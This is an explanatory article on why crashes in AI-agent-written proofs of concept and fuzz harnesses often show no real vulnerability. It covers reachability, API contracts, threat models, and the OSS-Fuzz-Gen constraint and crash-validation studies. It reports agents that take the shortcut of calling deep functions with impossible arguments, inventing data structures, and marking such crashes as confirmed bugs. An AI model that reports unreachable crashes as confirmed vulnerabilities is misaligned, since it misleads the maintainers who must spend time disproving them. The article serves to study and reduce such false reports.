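# Unreachable crashes and precondition violations in agent-written proofs of concept

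## What a crash shows, and what else a vulnerability needs

In software security, a proof of concept is a program or input that triggers a suspected flaw so that others can see it. Researchers have long attached them to bug reports, and AI agents, which are language models that read code, run commands and act on the results in a loop, now write them too. In C and C++ software, where programs can read and write memory with few checks, the demonstration is usually a crash. The agent runs its proof of concept, the software under test stops and reports a memory error, and the agent marks the flaw as confirmed.

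A real crash in a proof of concept doesn't show that an attacker could cause it, because an agent can call a function deep inside a program with values that the rest of the program never passes to it. If no attacker could cause the crash in real use, it is a false confirmation, which is easy to produce but hard to disprove. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the same imbalance for wrong AI-written reports in general, where prompting a model to find a "problem" takes little effort but the people who maintain the code need time and money to answer.

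### Fuzzers, harnesses and sanitizers

A fuzzer runs code on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. The common kind is coverage-guided, which means it records which inputs execute more of the code and bases further inputs on those, as the documentation for Google's Fuchsia operating system explains. A complete program already has a way to receive these inputs, such as a file it opens. A library, which is code for other programs to call, does not, so somebody has to write a harness, which some papers call a fuzz driver. This small program sets up the library and passes the fuzzer's bytes to chosen functions. Harnesses are easy to get wrong, and Sherman and Nagy report in *No Harness, No Problem* that subtle mistakes in initialisation, arguments or call order often produce hundreds of false crashes.

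Many memory errors cause no visible failure. A program that writes one byte past the end of a buffer may only change a neighbouring variable and keep running. A sanitizer is a compiler add-on that exposes such errors. According to Google's guide to its fuzzing tool ClusterFuzzLite, the compiler inserts extra checks into the program, which crashes when a check fails. The standard sanitizer for memory errors is AddressSanitizer (ASan), maintained by the LLVM compiler project. LLVM's manual page, *AddressSanitizer*, says that ASan detects accesses outside a buffer, use of freed memory, and double frees, among other faults, and roughly halves the program's speed. ASan's report gives the type of error and a stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the offending line.

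An older copy of the LLVM manual states that ASan should not produce false positives, and advises anyone who believes they have found one to "look again; most likely it is a true positive!" That is sound as a statement about memory accesses. The tool reports an illegal access because one took place in that run.

### Why agents treat the report as confirmation

A language model can convincingly describe a bug that does not exist, but its description cannot make ASan report an error. That makes the sanitizer attractive for automatically checking an agent's findings, especially when the agent works through a large codebase unsupervised.

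Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how the AI company Anthropic set up such agents. Each one reads the code for possible bugs, runs the project to test its suspicions, and either concludes that there is no bug or produces a report with a proof of concept. A second agent then reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. They write that memory errors suit this process because tools such as ASan "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". As evidence, they cite 112 bugs that an earlier model found in the Firefox browser, all of which proved to be true positives. Mozilla had a similar experience. Its early trials, in which models only read code, raised too many false alarms to scale, and this changed when it used agents that build and run test cases.

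Both records are impressive, but they come from a favourable setting. Anthropic's agents ran the actual project, and many of the Firefox test cases that Mozilla has published are web content, which an attacker could serve to a victim. Because the input entered through the program's normal interface, a single run showed both that an illegal access occurs and that outside data can cause it. When a harness passes the input to the code instead, a run shows only that the illegal access occurs, but the report looks exactly the same.

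FuzzingBrain, a project that generates and audits harnesses, explains why the mistake is hard to spot. A faulty harness typically passes the library something invalid, such as an oversized length, a null pointer or an object it has already freed. The illegal access then happens in the library's code and the stack trace ends there, so the crash looks like a library bug even though the error is in the caller.

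### The terms of the question

The CVE Program, which runs the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under these rules, behaviour without a security impact should not count. A crash in a harness may indicate a weakness, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can exploit it. Determining that requires examining the code around the function and the people who use it.

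A precondition is what must be true of a function's arguments and the program's state before the call. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of crxDecodePlane, an internal function of the photo-decoding library LibRaw. The function receives a bare memory address and, without checking, treats whatever is there as a complete image structure. Its precondition is that the address points to such a structure. For a library's public functions, the documented rules on call order, valid values and who frees memory make up the API contract.

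An entry point is a place where outside data enters the program, such as a network handler, a file parser or a public library function. The attack surface is the set of entry points that an attacker can send data to. It depends on the project's threat model, its statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker controls and what the project protects.

### The test as an overlap of two sets

A "call" to a function here means its arguments together with the state of the program at that moment. Let C be the set of calls on which the function crashes, and let R be the set of calls that attacker input at some entry point can produce. The crash is reachable only if C and R overlap. Someone who writes a harness can pick any call in C, so a successful run proves that C is not empty but doesn't show whether attacker input can produce any of the calls in it.

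Suppose a function copies n bytes into a 32-byte buffer, and its only caller takes n from a network packet and rejects any value above 31. The buffer overflows when n is 33 or more, so C is {33, 34, 35, …}. R is {0, …, 31}, so the two sets don't overlap. A harness that passes n = 64 will crash and ASan will correctly report an overflow, but this doesn't show that the program is vulnerable.

If the caller's limit is 40 instead, R grows to {0, …, 40}, the eight values from 33 to 40 lie in both sets, and the bug is real. The harness with n = 64 gives the same crash and the same report as before, but it is still poor evidence because 64 lies outside R. A maintainer who rejected the report for that reason would be right that the proof of concept is flawed but would miss a real bug. A packet with n = 33 would have shown that the bug is real.

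Proving an overlap is easier than ruling one out, because it takes only one input that travels from an entry point to the crash. Ruling one out requires accounting for every caller and every value, and it is easy to underestimate R. For instance, if n in the example is a signed integer, a check that rejects only values above 31 lets −1 through, and the copy routine then treats −1 as a very large length.

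Carlini and colleagues report a 27-year-old bug of this general kind in the operating system OpenBSD. The crash requires a network packet containing a number that is both at or below one point and above a later one, which is impossible in ordinary arithmetic. But OpenBSD compared these 32-bit numbers by the sign of their difference, and it never checked how far away the packet's number could be. A value about 2^31 away overflows the sign in both comparisons, so both come out true. A reviewer who used ordinary arithmetic to rule out the crash would have left a remotely triggerable bug unfixed.

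Real functions also tend to have a chain of callers, each of which narrows R a little. *Reactive Bottom-Up Testing* (Muralee, Cherupattamoolayil and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a function, add_elem, allocates a buffer whose size comes from a record and then copies a given number of bytes into it. Called directly, add_elem can crash if the record is missing, the source data is missing, the source is too short, or the new buffer is too small.

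The caller of add_elem, process_req, always supplies a valid record, so the first crash cannot happen. For an "update" request, process_req sets the record's size to the length it is about to copy, so the buffer fits. For a "new" request, it copies a fixed three-character header, so the source is neither missing nor short, but the buffer's size comes from the length of the incoming data. One level further up, the function that reads from the network makes only "new" requests, so only one of the four crashes remains. If one or two bytes arrive on the network connection, the program allocates a buffer of that size and copies three bytes into it. A harness for add_elem would produce all four crashes, and a reader could not tell from the ASan reports which one can happen in the program.

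### Four ways to fail the test

In the simplest failure, no entry point leads to the function. For example, only the project's own tests may call it, or it may belong to a demonstration that nobody ships. R is then empty, whatever C contains. To guard against this, Amusuo and colleagues exclude test code and count only functions at the top of the call graph (the map of which functions call which others) as entry points. Code that runs only in developers' builds raises the same problem. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, excludes issues that appear only with features meant for development or debugging.

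More often a path exists, but the callers along it rule out the arguments or state that the crash needs. The 32-byte buffer with a limit of 31 is one example. Another, from FuzzingBrain, is png_handle_IHDR, the internal function that reads the header of a PNG image. A harness can call it in a state that no actual PNG file would produce. *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases* (2019) uses the term "soft positives" for crashes in functions that rely on higher-level code to check their input.

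A library's public functions need a different criterion, because any program may call them in any way. A crash in one of these functions does not demonstrate a vulnerability if the call breaks the documented API contract. Sherman and Nagy found three such crashes in harnesses that a tool named Hopper had generated for the geometry library libGEOS. One harness never registered the error handler that a program is supposed to use to exit after an error, and the crashes disappeared once the researchers added it. Another did not check for the null value that the library returns on failure, and went on to use an object that was by then corrupt. The third freed an object twice. Sherman and Nagy write that developers almost always dismiss reports like these. The maintainers of the file-transfer tool curl reject reports of behaviour that their API documentation already rules out.

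The misuse can still be a vulnerability in an application if an attacker can make that application free the object twice. Likewise, under the CVE Program's rules, if there is a secure way to use a piece of functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE entry. A single entry covers the problem only if there is no secure way to use the functionality.

Finally, the call may be possible only for someone the project already trusts. The Linux threat model excludes anything that the root user, the machine's administrator, does with root's ordinary powers. It also excludes crashes from mounting a maliciously crafted file system image, because mounting is a privileged operation and the administrator is responsible for the medium. An agent that builds such an image and crashes the kernel has found an ordinary bug under this threat model. The Linux kernel documentation says that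 most of the bugs sent to its security team are ordinary bugs that the senders misjudged because they did not know the threat model. The text in Jonathan Corbet's patch to that guidance says the same of many AI-generated reports.

A threat model can also make R larger than an outsider would guess. Firefox runs the code that displays web pages in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, and Mozilla assumes that an attacker may already have taken over that process. An agent looking for ways out of the sandbox is therefore allowed to rewrite Firefox's own source code, as long as the changed code runs only inside the sandboxed process. A reader who didn't know the threat model would call that cheating. When ASan reports a memory error, Mozilla also rates it as serious without building an exploit, because it assumes that enough effort could turn any such error into one. That rule concerns what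 an attacker could do with a crash, and it applies once it is clear that the attacker can cause the crash.

A crash that fails the test may still deserve a fix. Under the Linux threat model, people should still report such bugs where the kernel could do better, and developers handle them through the normal process. According to *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases*, the practical reason is that later development can turn a soft positive into a real error. In the buffer example, editing a caller changes R even if nobody touches the function and C stays the same. A developer who raises the limit from 31 to 40 for an unrelated reason creates the vulnerability.

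### Why anyone calls internal functions directly

Testing a program only from the outside, which Muralee and colleagues call top-down testing, usually finds crashes that are real bugs, because every input has to pass the program's own checks. But each check rejects some inputs, so the deeper a function is in the call graph, the fewer of the fuzzer's inputs reach it. The fuzzer also has no way to distinguish the program states that will matter later from those that won't, so it spends much of its time on states that don't matter.

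Bottom-up testing calls the function of interest directly. This skips the earlier checks, so the tester doesn't have to build, for example, a valid image file that leads the program to the right line. It is also much faster. When Muralee and colleagues fuzzed functions with known vulnerabilities this way, they crashed most of them, after two seconds on average. An agent that suspects a function ten calls deep faces the same choice. It can work out a complete input that gets through all ten calls, or write a short program that calls the function with a bad length. If the task is to produce a crash, the short program is the easiest way to finish it.

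The direct call saves work by skipping the evidence about R. Google's harness generator, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, works bottom-up, and its own triage marked about 70% of the crashes in one large evaluation as false.

Testers can supply the missing evidence before the run or after it. Muralee and colleagues call the first approach proactive. The harness builds only states that the real program could produce, as a careful unit test does. This takes a lot of manual work, all of it wasted if the function has no bug. Amusuo and colleagues add that a harness with overly strict limits can miss real bugs. In the buffer example, a harness author who thought the limit was 31 when it was 40 would never try the eight values that expose the bug. The reactive approach lets the harness call the function with any input, then checks only the calls that crashed against what the callers can pass.

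## OSS-Fuzz-Gen: harnesses that call internal functions with impossible arguments

OSS-Fuzz is a free Google service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. It relies on handwritten harnesses, which leave much of the code untested because writing a good one takes time and close knowledge of the project. In 2023 Google began using language models to write harnesses, in a system called OSS-Fuzz-Gen. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) credits this work with raising coverage and finding new vulnerabilities in critical software such as the encryption library OpenSSL. Amusuo and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, published the first description of OSS-Fuzz-Gen's design in October 2025. They also tried to prevent its false crashes by telling the language model what each function expects.

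### How the system picks and tests a function

OSS-Fuzz-Gen looks for functions that the existing harnesses rarely or never execute. Projects in OSS-Fuzz usually already have harnesses for their public functions, so the functions it finds tend to be deep in the call graph and rely on higher-level code to prepare their data.

The system works on each function in a loop of three stages. In the writing stage, an agent called the Prototyper writes the first harness, and in later rounds the Enhancer revises it. Both can search the project's code and run the compiler. The execution stage fuzzes the harness. In the analysis stage, the Coverage Analyzer reads the coverage report and suggests how to reach more code. If the harness crashed, the Crash Analyzer uses a debugger to decide whether the fault lies in the program or in the harness. The Enhancer then receives the results. The loop ends when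 the system classifies a crash as a real bug, when coverage stops rising, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The writing agents get plenty of information about the project. Google (2024) described indexing the OSS-Fuzz projects so that prompts could include function and type definitions, cross-references and existing unit tests. The Crash Analyzer examines the crash itself but doesn't systematically work out what the rest of the program could pass to the function, so it can attribute a crash to a bug in the program even when no real caller could cause it.

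### Random bytes in place of an image

Amusuo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a harness for crxDecodePlane, the LibRaw function that treats a bare memory address as a complete image structure. LibRaw's programmers declared this function "protected", which in C++ means that outside code can't call it, so the harness goes through a wrapper. It takes up to 2,048 bytes from the fuzzer, puts them in a buffer and passes the buffer's address to crxDecodePlane, along with a plane number from 0 to 3. (A plane is one of the grids of pixel values that make up the photo.)

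The function expects a CrxImage, a structure in LibRaw's *crx.cpp*. The structure begins with small numbers such as the image's width, its height, and how many rows and columns of tiles (the rectangular pieces into which the format divides a picture) it has. A pointer to the array of tiles follows. On an ordinary 64-bit machine, the number of tile rows is the structure's fourteenth byte. crxDecodePlane reads that byte first, so if the buffer is shorter than 14 bytes, it reads past the end and ASan stops the program. A fuzzer normally tries an empty input at the start, which gives an empty buffer.

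Making the buffer larger doesn't help much. If the byte for the number of tile rows is zero, the function has nothing to process and returns safely. Otherwise, it treats eight more random bytes as the address of the tile array and tries to read from that address, which is almost never one the program may use. A fuzzer tries so many inputs that the harness will crash almost at once.

No choice of random bytes would fix this, because a valid pointer has to refer to memory that the program has allocated. *Liberating Libraries through Automated Fuzz Driver Generation* (Toffalini, Badoux and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the video library libvpx. The library's decoder object contains internal pointers, so a harness can fill the video frame with fuzzer data but has to call the library's initialiser to set up the decoder.

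When LibRaw decodes a photo in Canon's CR3 format, one function first reads the image's dimensions and number of planes from the file and rejects unsupported values. Then crxLoadRaw creates an empty CrxImage and passes it to crxSetupImageData, which fills in the sizes, rejects impossible dimensions, calculates the number of tiles and calls a helper to allocate the tile array. If any of this fails, LibRaw raises an exception and never calls crxDecodePlane. Otherwise, a loop calls crxDecodePlane once for each of the image's nPlanes planes, numbered from 0 to nPlanes - 1.

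The harness should have gone through the same preparation. It kept the plane number below 4, which matches LibRaw's limit of four planes. But the format also allows images with a single plane, and for those even plane 1 breaks the precondition.

This makes the crash a false positive but doesn't prove that crxDecodePlane is safe. An attacker might still be able to craft a CR3 file that passes every check but produces a CrxImage with contradictory fields. To test for that, a harness would have to fuzz the file and let LibRaw build the structure from it. The generated harness substitutes its own structure, so its crashes don't show whether a file could cause them.

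### Writing the preconditions down first

Older harness generators, which use program analysis instead of a language model, often imitate calls in existing code, so their harnesses tend to satisfy unwritten preconditions. A language model has to infer how to call each function. Amusuo and colleagues therefore added an agent, the Function Analyzer, that runs before the Prototyper and writes a list of instructions, which they call constraints.

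The agent receives the function's source code and can search the rest of the project. Its prompt sets out the steps: find the function's parameters and callers, work out what the function assumes about each parameter, see how the callers construct the arguments, and look for setup and cleanup functions that usually accompany the call. The constraints come in four kinds:

- how to construct an input, including which functions create it and whether fuzzer data can fill it directly;
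- limits on a single variable, such as a range, a minimum buffer size or a ban on null pointers;
- relationships between inputs, such as a pointer and the number that gives the size of its buffer;
- functions that the harness has to call before or after the target.

For crxDecodePlane, the agent wrote four constraints: the first argument must be a valid pointer to a CrxImage, crxLoadRaw should initialise this structure, the harness must call crxSetupImageData first, and the plane number must be less than nPlanes. It gave a reason for each. The constraints agree with LibRaw's source and would rule out the original harness.

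The four constraints are still hard to satisfy. crxLoadRaw keeps its CrxImage in a local variable, decodes the whole picture and then frees the image's memory, so a harness can't call it and receive a finished structure. The harness writer has to either reproduce the first half of crxLoadRaw or pass a complete file through LibRaw's normal interface. Reproducing it means calling crxSetupImageData directly, which has its own preconditions. For example, it takes the address of a buffer for the decoded pixels but not the buffer's size, so a harness that supplies too small a buffer can satisfy all four constraints and still produce a false overflow.

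### What the constraints changed

The experiment ran between July and September 2025 on 1,555 functions from 336 OSS-Fuzz projects. The agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers divided the functions into three sets and ran OSS-Fuzz-Gen on each set twice, once applying the constraints and once ignoring them. Each function got ten trials of up to five rounds, and every harness ran for five minutes.

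| Set | Functions | All crashes, without → with constraints | Crashes labelled false, without → with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 1,858 → 1,810 | 1,307 → 1,249 |
| 2 | 510 | 1,577 → 1,450 | 1,082 → 1,026 |
| 3 | 535 | 1,645 → 1,575 | 1,194 → 1,115 |
| Total | 1,555 | 5,080 → 4,835 | 3,583 → 3,390 |

Crashes fell by 245, or 4.8%. (The published total of 15.0% is the sum of the three sets' percentages.) Crashes labelled false fell by 193, or 5.4%, so their share of all crashes hardly changed, from 70.5% to 70.1%. Coverage dropped by between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points in each set, so the constrained harnesses' lower crash count isn't simply the result of testing much less code.

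Even this small gain is uncertain. The labels come from OSS-Fuzz-Gen's own triage. Amusuo and colleagues added a second agent to judge crashes afterwards, and it rejected more than half of those that the Crash Analyzer had blamed on the program. The second set had the largest fall but is also the hardest to interpret. Of the 127 crashes it lost, the triage had not labelled 71 as false, whereas the number of such crashes grew slightly in the other two sets. The constraints may have removed false crashes that the triage had mistaken for real ones, or they may have hidden real bugs, and the counts don't show which.

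The harnesses improved much more. For the first set, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared about 900 harnesses from each run with the constraints for their functions. The share of harnesses that satisfied every constraint rose from 38.9% without the list to 63.1% with it, and the share of individual constraints satisfied rose from 73.2% to 86.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the constraints and the harnesses, and the researchers checked only five functions by hand. Still, an increase of 24 percentage points is large, and it suggests that the writing agents had been missing preconditions they could have found in the source code. The extra agent adds only about two cents to a total cost of 94 cents per harness.

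### Why most false crashes remained

One reason is that 37% of the harnesses still broke at least one constraint, and breaking one is enough to cause a crash. Even with a valid plane number, a crxDecodePlane harness will crash if the image pointer is wrong.

Amusuo and colleagues also examined 20 crashes that the constraints had failed to prevent, half labelled false and half real. Twelve happened in functions that the Function Analyzer had never looked at. Besides its target, a harness usually also calls functions that create objects, load data and clean up, and the agent had written no constraints for these. Following a constraint can make this worse, as with crxSetupImageData, because each setup function that the constraints require is another function the harness must call correctly.

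Four more crashes happened one or two calls below the target, where the agent hadn't worked out what the code needed. In three cases the list of constraints was incomplete. One of these was a double free, in which a callback (a function the harness gives the library to call later) freed a pointer that the library also freed, and no constraint covered what callbacks may do. The last crash happened because the Coverage Analyzer suggested a change that would reach more code but violated a constraint. The analysis agents' prompts included the constraints to prevent such suggestions.

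Twenty crashes are too few for precise percentages, especially since half of them were labelled "real". Still, 16 of the 20 lay outside what the Function Analyzer examines, so better constraints for the target alone would probably not have helped much. Amusuo and colleagues suggest retrieving constraints for each additional function while the harness writer is working, which would take more time and money. They also discuss fuzzing only from public entry points and steering the fuzzer towards the deep function. That would avoid most invalid states, but every input would have to run through all the code in between, and nobody has measured whether the reduction in false crashes justifies the slower search.

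Overly strict constraints can also hide real bugs, as in the earlier buffer example. The agent adds to that risk by inferring what a function expects partly from how its callers behave, so it may record as a rule something that holds in normal use but that no check enforces. A harness writer could also satisfy all four crxDecodePlane constraints with one small, ordinary image and never test the strange combinations of sizes that a malicious CR3 file might produce.

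### Later tests and newer models

Other research groups have since used OSS-Fuzz-Gen as a baseline for their own tools. Their comparisons show how often generated harnesses still crash for reasons other than a real bug, though none isolates the effect of the constraints.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the worst result for OSS-Fuzz-Gen in *Thinking More, Harnessing Better*. They tested 25 C projects and ran each harness for 24 hours, then removed duplicates and crashes in the harness code itself and inspected the rest by hand. One of OSS-Fuzz-Gen's 47 unique crashes was a genuine bug. In 28 others the harness broke an API contract, in 12 it mishandled the lifetime of a resource, for instance by freeing it twice, and the remaining 6 came from other memory errors in the harness. Their own tool, SynapseFlow, groups functions that pass the same data structures to one another and builds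 the harness in stages, checking each stage and going back when one fails. They counted 31 of its 40 crashes as genuine.

That comparison depends on a generous definition of "genuine". Seventeen of SynapseFlow's 31 bugs are in functions that their projects explicitly mark as unsafe. The caller of such a function has to guarantee valid arguments, so a crash on invalid ones normally means the caller broke the contract. Another seven bugs are in deprecated functions. Counting only bugs in ordinary functions would leave SynapseFlow with 7 of 40 and OSS-Fuzz-Gen with none, because OSS-Fuzz-Gen's single bug was in an unsafe function.

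*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used more recent models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to compare the kinds of information a harness writer can receive. Examples of how other code uses the function helped most. With the project's header files alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced working harnesses for 49 of 85 functions. Adding usage examples raised this to 64, while adding the function's own source code raised it only to 55. This supports the Function Analyzer's approach of reading the callers. When the models lacked such information, they sometimes made it up. For the DNS server BIND 9, a model wrote its own function to create a buffer object instead of calling the library's initialiser, similar to the made-up image in the LibRaw harness.

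Their improved generator, HarnessAgent, produced working harnesses for 1,854 functions in 11 libraries. Of the resulting crashes, 15 were real bugs and 43 (74%) were false positives. The similarity to OSS-Fuzz-Gen's 70% is partly coincidence, because Amusuo and colleagues counted crashes differently. Still, newer models and better information hadn't solved the problem.

HarnessAgent also accepts a harness only if it runs for 60 seconds without crashing. That test would have rejected the crxDecodePlane harness immediately. It would also reject a correct harness that finds a real bug within a minute, as direct calls to vulnerable functions usually did in Muralee and colleagues' tests. A short trial run also misses some invalid harnesses. In *FuzzAgent*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested PromptFuzz, another generator that relies on a trial run. It rejected 20,737 harnesses, but 84 of the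 89 possible bugs that the remaining harnesses found were false.

False crashes also occur when no language model is involved. Toffalini and colleagues' harness generator, libErator, doesn't use one and calls only a library's public functions, but only about 25% of the crashes it reported were real. Kilian and Ingram describe OSS-Fuzz itself as having a "near-zero false positive rate", though they give no figures. The two claims are compatible because OSS-Fuzz mostly runs harnesses that the projects' own maintainers look after.

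A case from Lyu and colleagues shows how even an accurate list of constraints can omit the one that matters. A generator called PromeFuzz wrote a harness for the video library libaom that let the fuzzer choose between two image formats, I420 and I444. I420 stores colour at reduced resolution, so its two colour planes need only a quarter of the memory they need in I444. The harness always allocated the smaller amount. Whenever the fuzzer chose I444, the encoder read past the end of a plane, and ASan reported an overflow several calls deep in libaom. PromeFuzz gave its language model a summary of the encoding function's rules, for example that timestamps must increase and that the library must support the format. The summary was correct and the harness met its rules, so the model judged the crash to be a library bug. The harness had broken a rule in the image format specification, which belongs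 to no particular function.

Lyu and colleagues' own system, FuzzAgent, inspects the objects in memory at the time of the crash and uses them to look up the relevant rule. In this case, the objects included an image marked I444 with colour planes of the wrong size. Across 20 libraries, FuzzAgent reported 128 possible bugs, of which 102 were genuine, and maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90. Missing constraints remained the largest known cause of false reports, accounting for 12 of the 26. In those cases, the agent had failed to find the relevant rule in the library's documentation. Sheng (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, instead checks the harness's source code against general rules before any fuzzing starts.

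## OSS-Fuzz-Gen: checking crashes against the function's real callers

Most false crashes remained despite the constraints, so Amusuo and colleagues also added a check after the run. A new agent, the Crash Validation Agent, examines only the crashes that OSS-Fuzz-Gen's Crash Analyzer has attributed to the program. It reads the code that calls the crashing function and decides whether the crash could happen when the real program runs.

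### How the agent judges a crash

Amusuo and colleagues call a crash feasible if someone can trigger it from one of the project's external entry points. They define these as the non-test functions at the top of the project's call graph. In the terms used earlier, the agent has to decide whether C, the calls that crash the function, overlaps with R, the calls that attacker input can produce.

The agent starts with the stack trace, the crash log and the Crash Analyzer's written explanation of the cause. It can search the project's files with shell commands and look up a function's source code by name. Its prompt sets out five steps:

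1. Find the function and the line where the crash happened.
2. Work out which input conditions caused it.
3. Find the places where the project calls the function, and see how each one builds the arguments.
4. Decide whether limits on those arguments would have prevented the crash.
5. Give a verdict and cite source code for each claim.

For the 32-byte buffer discussed earlier, step 2 should give the condition that n is 33 or more. Step 3 should lead to the caller that takes n from a network packet, and step 4 to the line that rejects any value above 31. The agent would then cite that line and reject the crash.

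When the agent rejects a crash, it also recommends a change to the harness, and OSS-Fuzz-Gen adds this recommendation to the Enhancer's prompt for the next round. If the rejection is correct, the next harness stops making the same invalid call. If it is wrong, the Enhancer may rewrite the harness to avoid a real bug, and fuzzing with that harness won't find the bug.

### A one-byte buffer in FlexBuffers

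The paper's example is flexbuffers::GetRoot, a function in FlatBuffers, Google's library for packing data into a compact binary form. FlexBuffers is the library's format for data whose structure the programmer doesn't know in advance. In the C++ source code (Google, 2017), GetRoot reads backwards from the end of the buffer. It reads the width of the main value from the last byte and the type from the byte before it, then steps back by the width to find the value. GetRoot receives the buffer's size but never checks that it is large enough. The harness passed a one-byte buffer, so the second read landed just before its start and ASan reported an overflow.

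The agent ruled this crash infeasible. It found that flatc, the library's command-line tool, calls VerifyBuffer on a FlexBuffers file before it calls GetRoot. VerifyBuffer rejects anything shorter than three bytes, and the crash occurs only with fewer than two. Both numbers match the library's source code. VerifyBuffer also checks that the width is 1, 2, 4 or 8 and that the value lies inside the buffer. If flatc always makes the calls in this order, the verdict is correct for files opened through flatc.

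However, GetRoot is a public function, so any program that uses the library can call it. Suppose a server receives FlexBuffers messages from the network and passes them to GetRoot without verifying them. A one-byte message would cause the same read that ASan reported, so for this server the crash is reachable. Reading one stray byte may do little harm, but a size check in GetRoot wouldn't make the server safe, because a longer message could give a width of 200, which would place the value far outside a small buffer. The server would read from there as soon as it used the value.

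Whether the server or the library is at fault depends on the API contract, which is unclear. The source code gives no minimum size for GetRoot. The C++ examples in FlatBuffers' guide to the format, *FlexBuffers*, pass buffers straight to GetRoot, and the guide never mentions verification. A comment in FlatBuffers' Java code shows a message loaded "from file or network" and passed directly to getRoot. Java checks every array access, so a short message can't cause a memory error there, but a C++ programmer could easily copy the pattern.

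The project gives a much clearer warning in its Rust library for the related FlatBuffers format, where it marks the function that skips verification as unsafe and says that callers must trust the data. If the C++ documentation had a similar warning, a harness that passed random bytes to GetRoot would plainly break the contract. Because it doesn't, a maintainer could reasonably call the missing check a bug, as Amusuo and colleagues do even though they agree that the crash is infeasible. The CVE Program would probably still assign any vulnerability to the server, because VerifyBuffer gives programs a secure way to read untrusted data.

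The verdict is therefore right about flatc but too broad for the library, partly because of the definition of an entry point. Because flatc calls GetRoot, GetRoot isn't at the top of the call graph and doesn't count as an entry point. If nothing in the project called it, it would count and the same crash would be judged feasible, even though an attacker could do the same things to other programs in either case. The definition can also wrongly include leftover functions that nothing calls any more, since they are at the top of the call graph too. For a library, the list of public functions and their documented rules would be a better starting point.

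### How many crashes the agent rejected

Amusuo and colleagues ran the agent on the same three sets of functions that they used to test the constraints:

| Set | Crashes blamed on the program | Rejected by the agent | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,092 | 626 | 57.3% |
| 2 | 840 | 548 | 65.2% |
| 3 | 853 | 522 | 61.2% |

Across the three sets, the agent rejected 1,696 of 2,785 crashes and left 1,089 for people to examine. These counts have a different base from those in the constraint experiment, so the two can't be combined. The agent costs 5.6 cents per harness, far less than the value of the time a maintainer would need to investigate one false report.

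The percentages measure how often the agent rejected a crash, though, and an agent that rejected every crash would score 100%. Nobody established which of the 2,785 crashes were real, so the number of real bugs among the rejected ones is unknown. If one rejection in 20 was wrong, the agent discarded about 85 real crashes.

### How reliable the verdicts were

To judge the agent's reasoning, Amusuo and colleagues read 20 of its analyses. They considered ten reliable, meaning that the agent had followed the steps and backed every claim with source code. Four of these concerned real bugs, which the researchers were preparing to report. With such a small sample, the true share of reliable analyses could plausibly be between about 27% and 73%. An unreliable analysis can still reach the right verdict by luck, so the result doesn't mean that half of the verdicts were wrong.

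Five of the ten unreliable analyses gave the wrong location for the crash, and another gave the wrong cause. Most of these errors started with the Crash Analyzer, whose explanation was wrong or left out part of what the program had done, so the validation agent filled the gaps with assumptions. In two other cases, the agent didn't consider all of the function's callers. In another it misjudged the crash conditions, and in the last it misjudged whether the limits on the arguments ruled out the crash.

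Mistakes about a crash's cause can also let false crashes through. PromeFuzz, the tool that attributed its own harness's mistake to the libaom library, uses a model to judge each crash from the stack trace and API summaries. When Lyu and colleagues tested it, only 0.32% of the bugs it reported were real.

Amusuo and colleagues also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, using the same prompt. It gave the same verdict in all three runs for 137 crashes (68%). Of these verdicts, 130 were "false positive" and six were "real" (the published figures leave one unaccounted for). The researchers treat consistency as a measure of accuracy because earlier studies found that the two are correlated in language models. They conclude that the agent is better at recognising false crashes than real ones.

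That conclusion is too strong, because an agent biased towards rejecting crashes would produce the same pattern. An agent that never looked at the code and rejected each crash with a probability of 88% would give the same verdict in all three runs on about 137 of 200 crashes, since 0.88³ + 0.12³ is about 0.68. The real agent probably isn't guessing, because a random one would be expected to call fewer than one of the 200 crashes real in all three runs. But it could still overlook the same caller in every run and reach the same wrong verdict three times.

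The disagreements between runs are more informative. Amusuo and colleagues examined ten of them:

- In five, the runs made different assumptions about how people use the software. For example, one run called a crash feasible because a variable under the user's control could be zero, and another assumed that users would never set it to zero.
- In four, the runs disagreed about whether an entry point leads to the crashing function. In one disagreement, a run accepted a crash because three public functions could trigger it, while another rejected it because the project itself uses those functions correctly.
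- In one, the runs identified different causes.

The case with the three public functions raises the same problem as GetRoot. Both runs may have read the code correctly, but they gave different answers because nobody had told the agent whether programs outside the project count as callers. Stating the project's entry points and threat model would solve this, whereas a better model might not. The case of the variable that could be zero is simpler. If the user might be an attacker, the agent has to assume the variable can have any value the program accepts.

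Changing the prompt affected the results even more than repeating the run did. A shorter prompt that stated the task but left out the steps gave different results from the detailed prompt in 60% of cases. The agent searched about as much with either prompt, averaging 6.2 tool calls with the short one and 6.9 with the detailed one. Without known answers, there is no way to tell which prompt gave better verdicts.

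### Rejecting assumptions one at a time

Two other studies tested similar checks on code with known answers, though neither started from crashes. *VulAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads source code for possible vulnerabilities and then tries to disprove them. Several specialised agents first flag anything suspicious. For each suspicion, another agent lists the conditions the attack needs, such as "the input is too long", and the path the attacker's data would take. A validator then compares each condition with the surrounding code, including the function's callers, and rejects the suspicion if a necessary condition cannot hold. A last agent checks whether safeguards block every remaining path.

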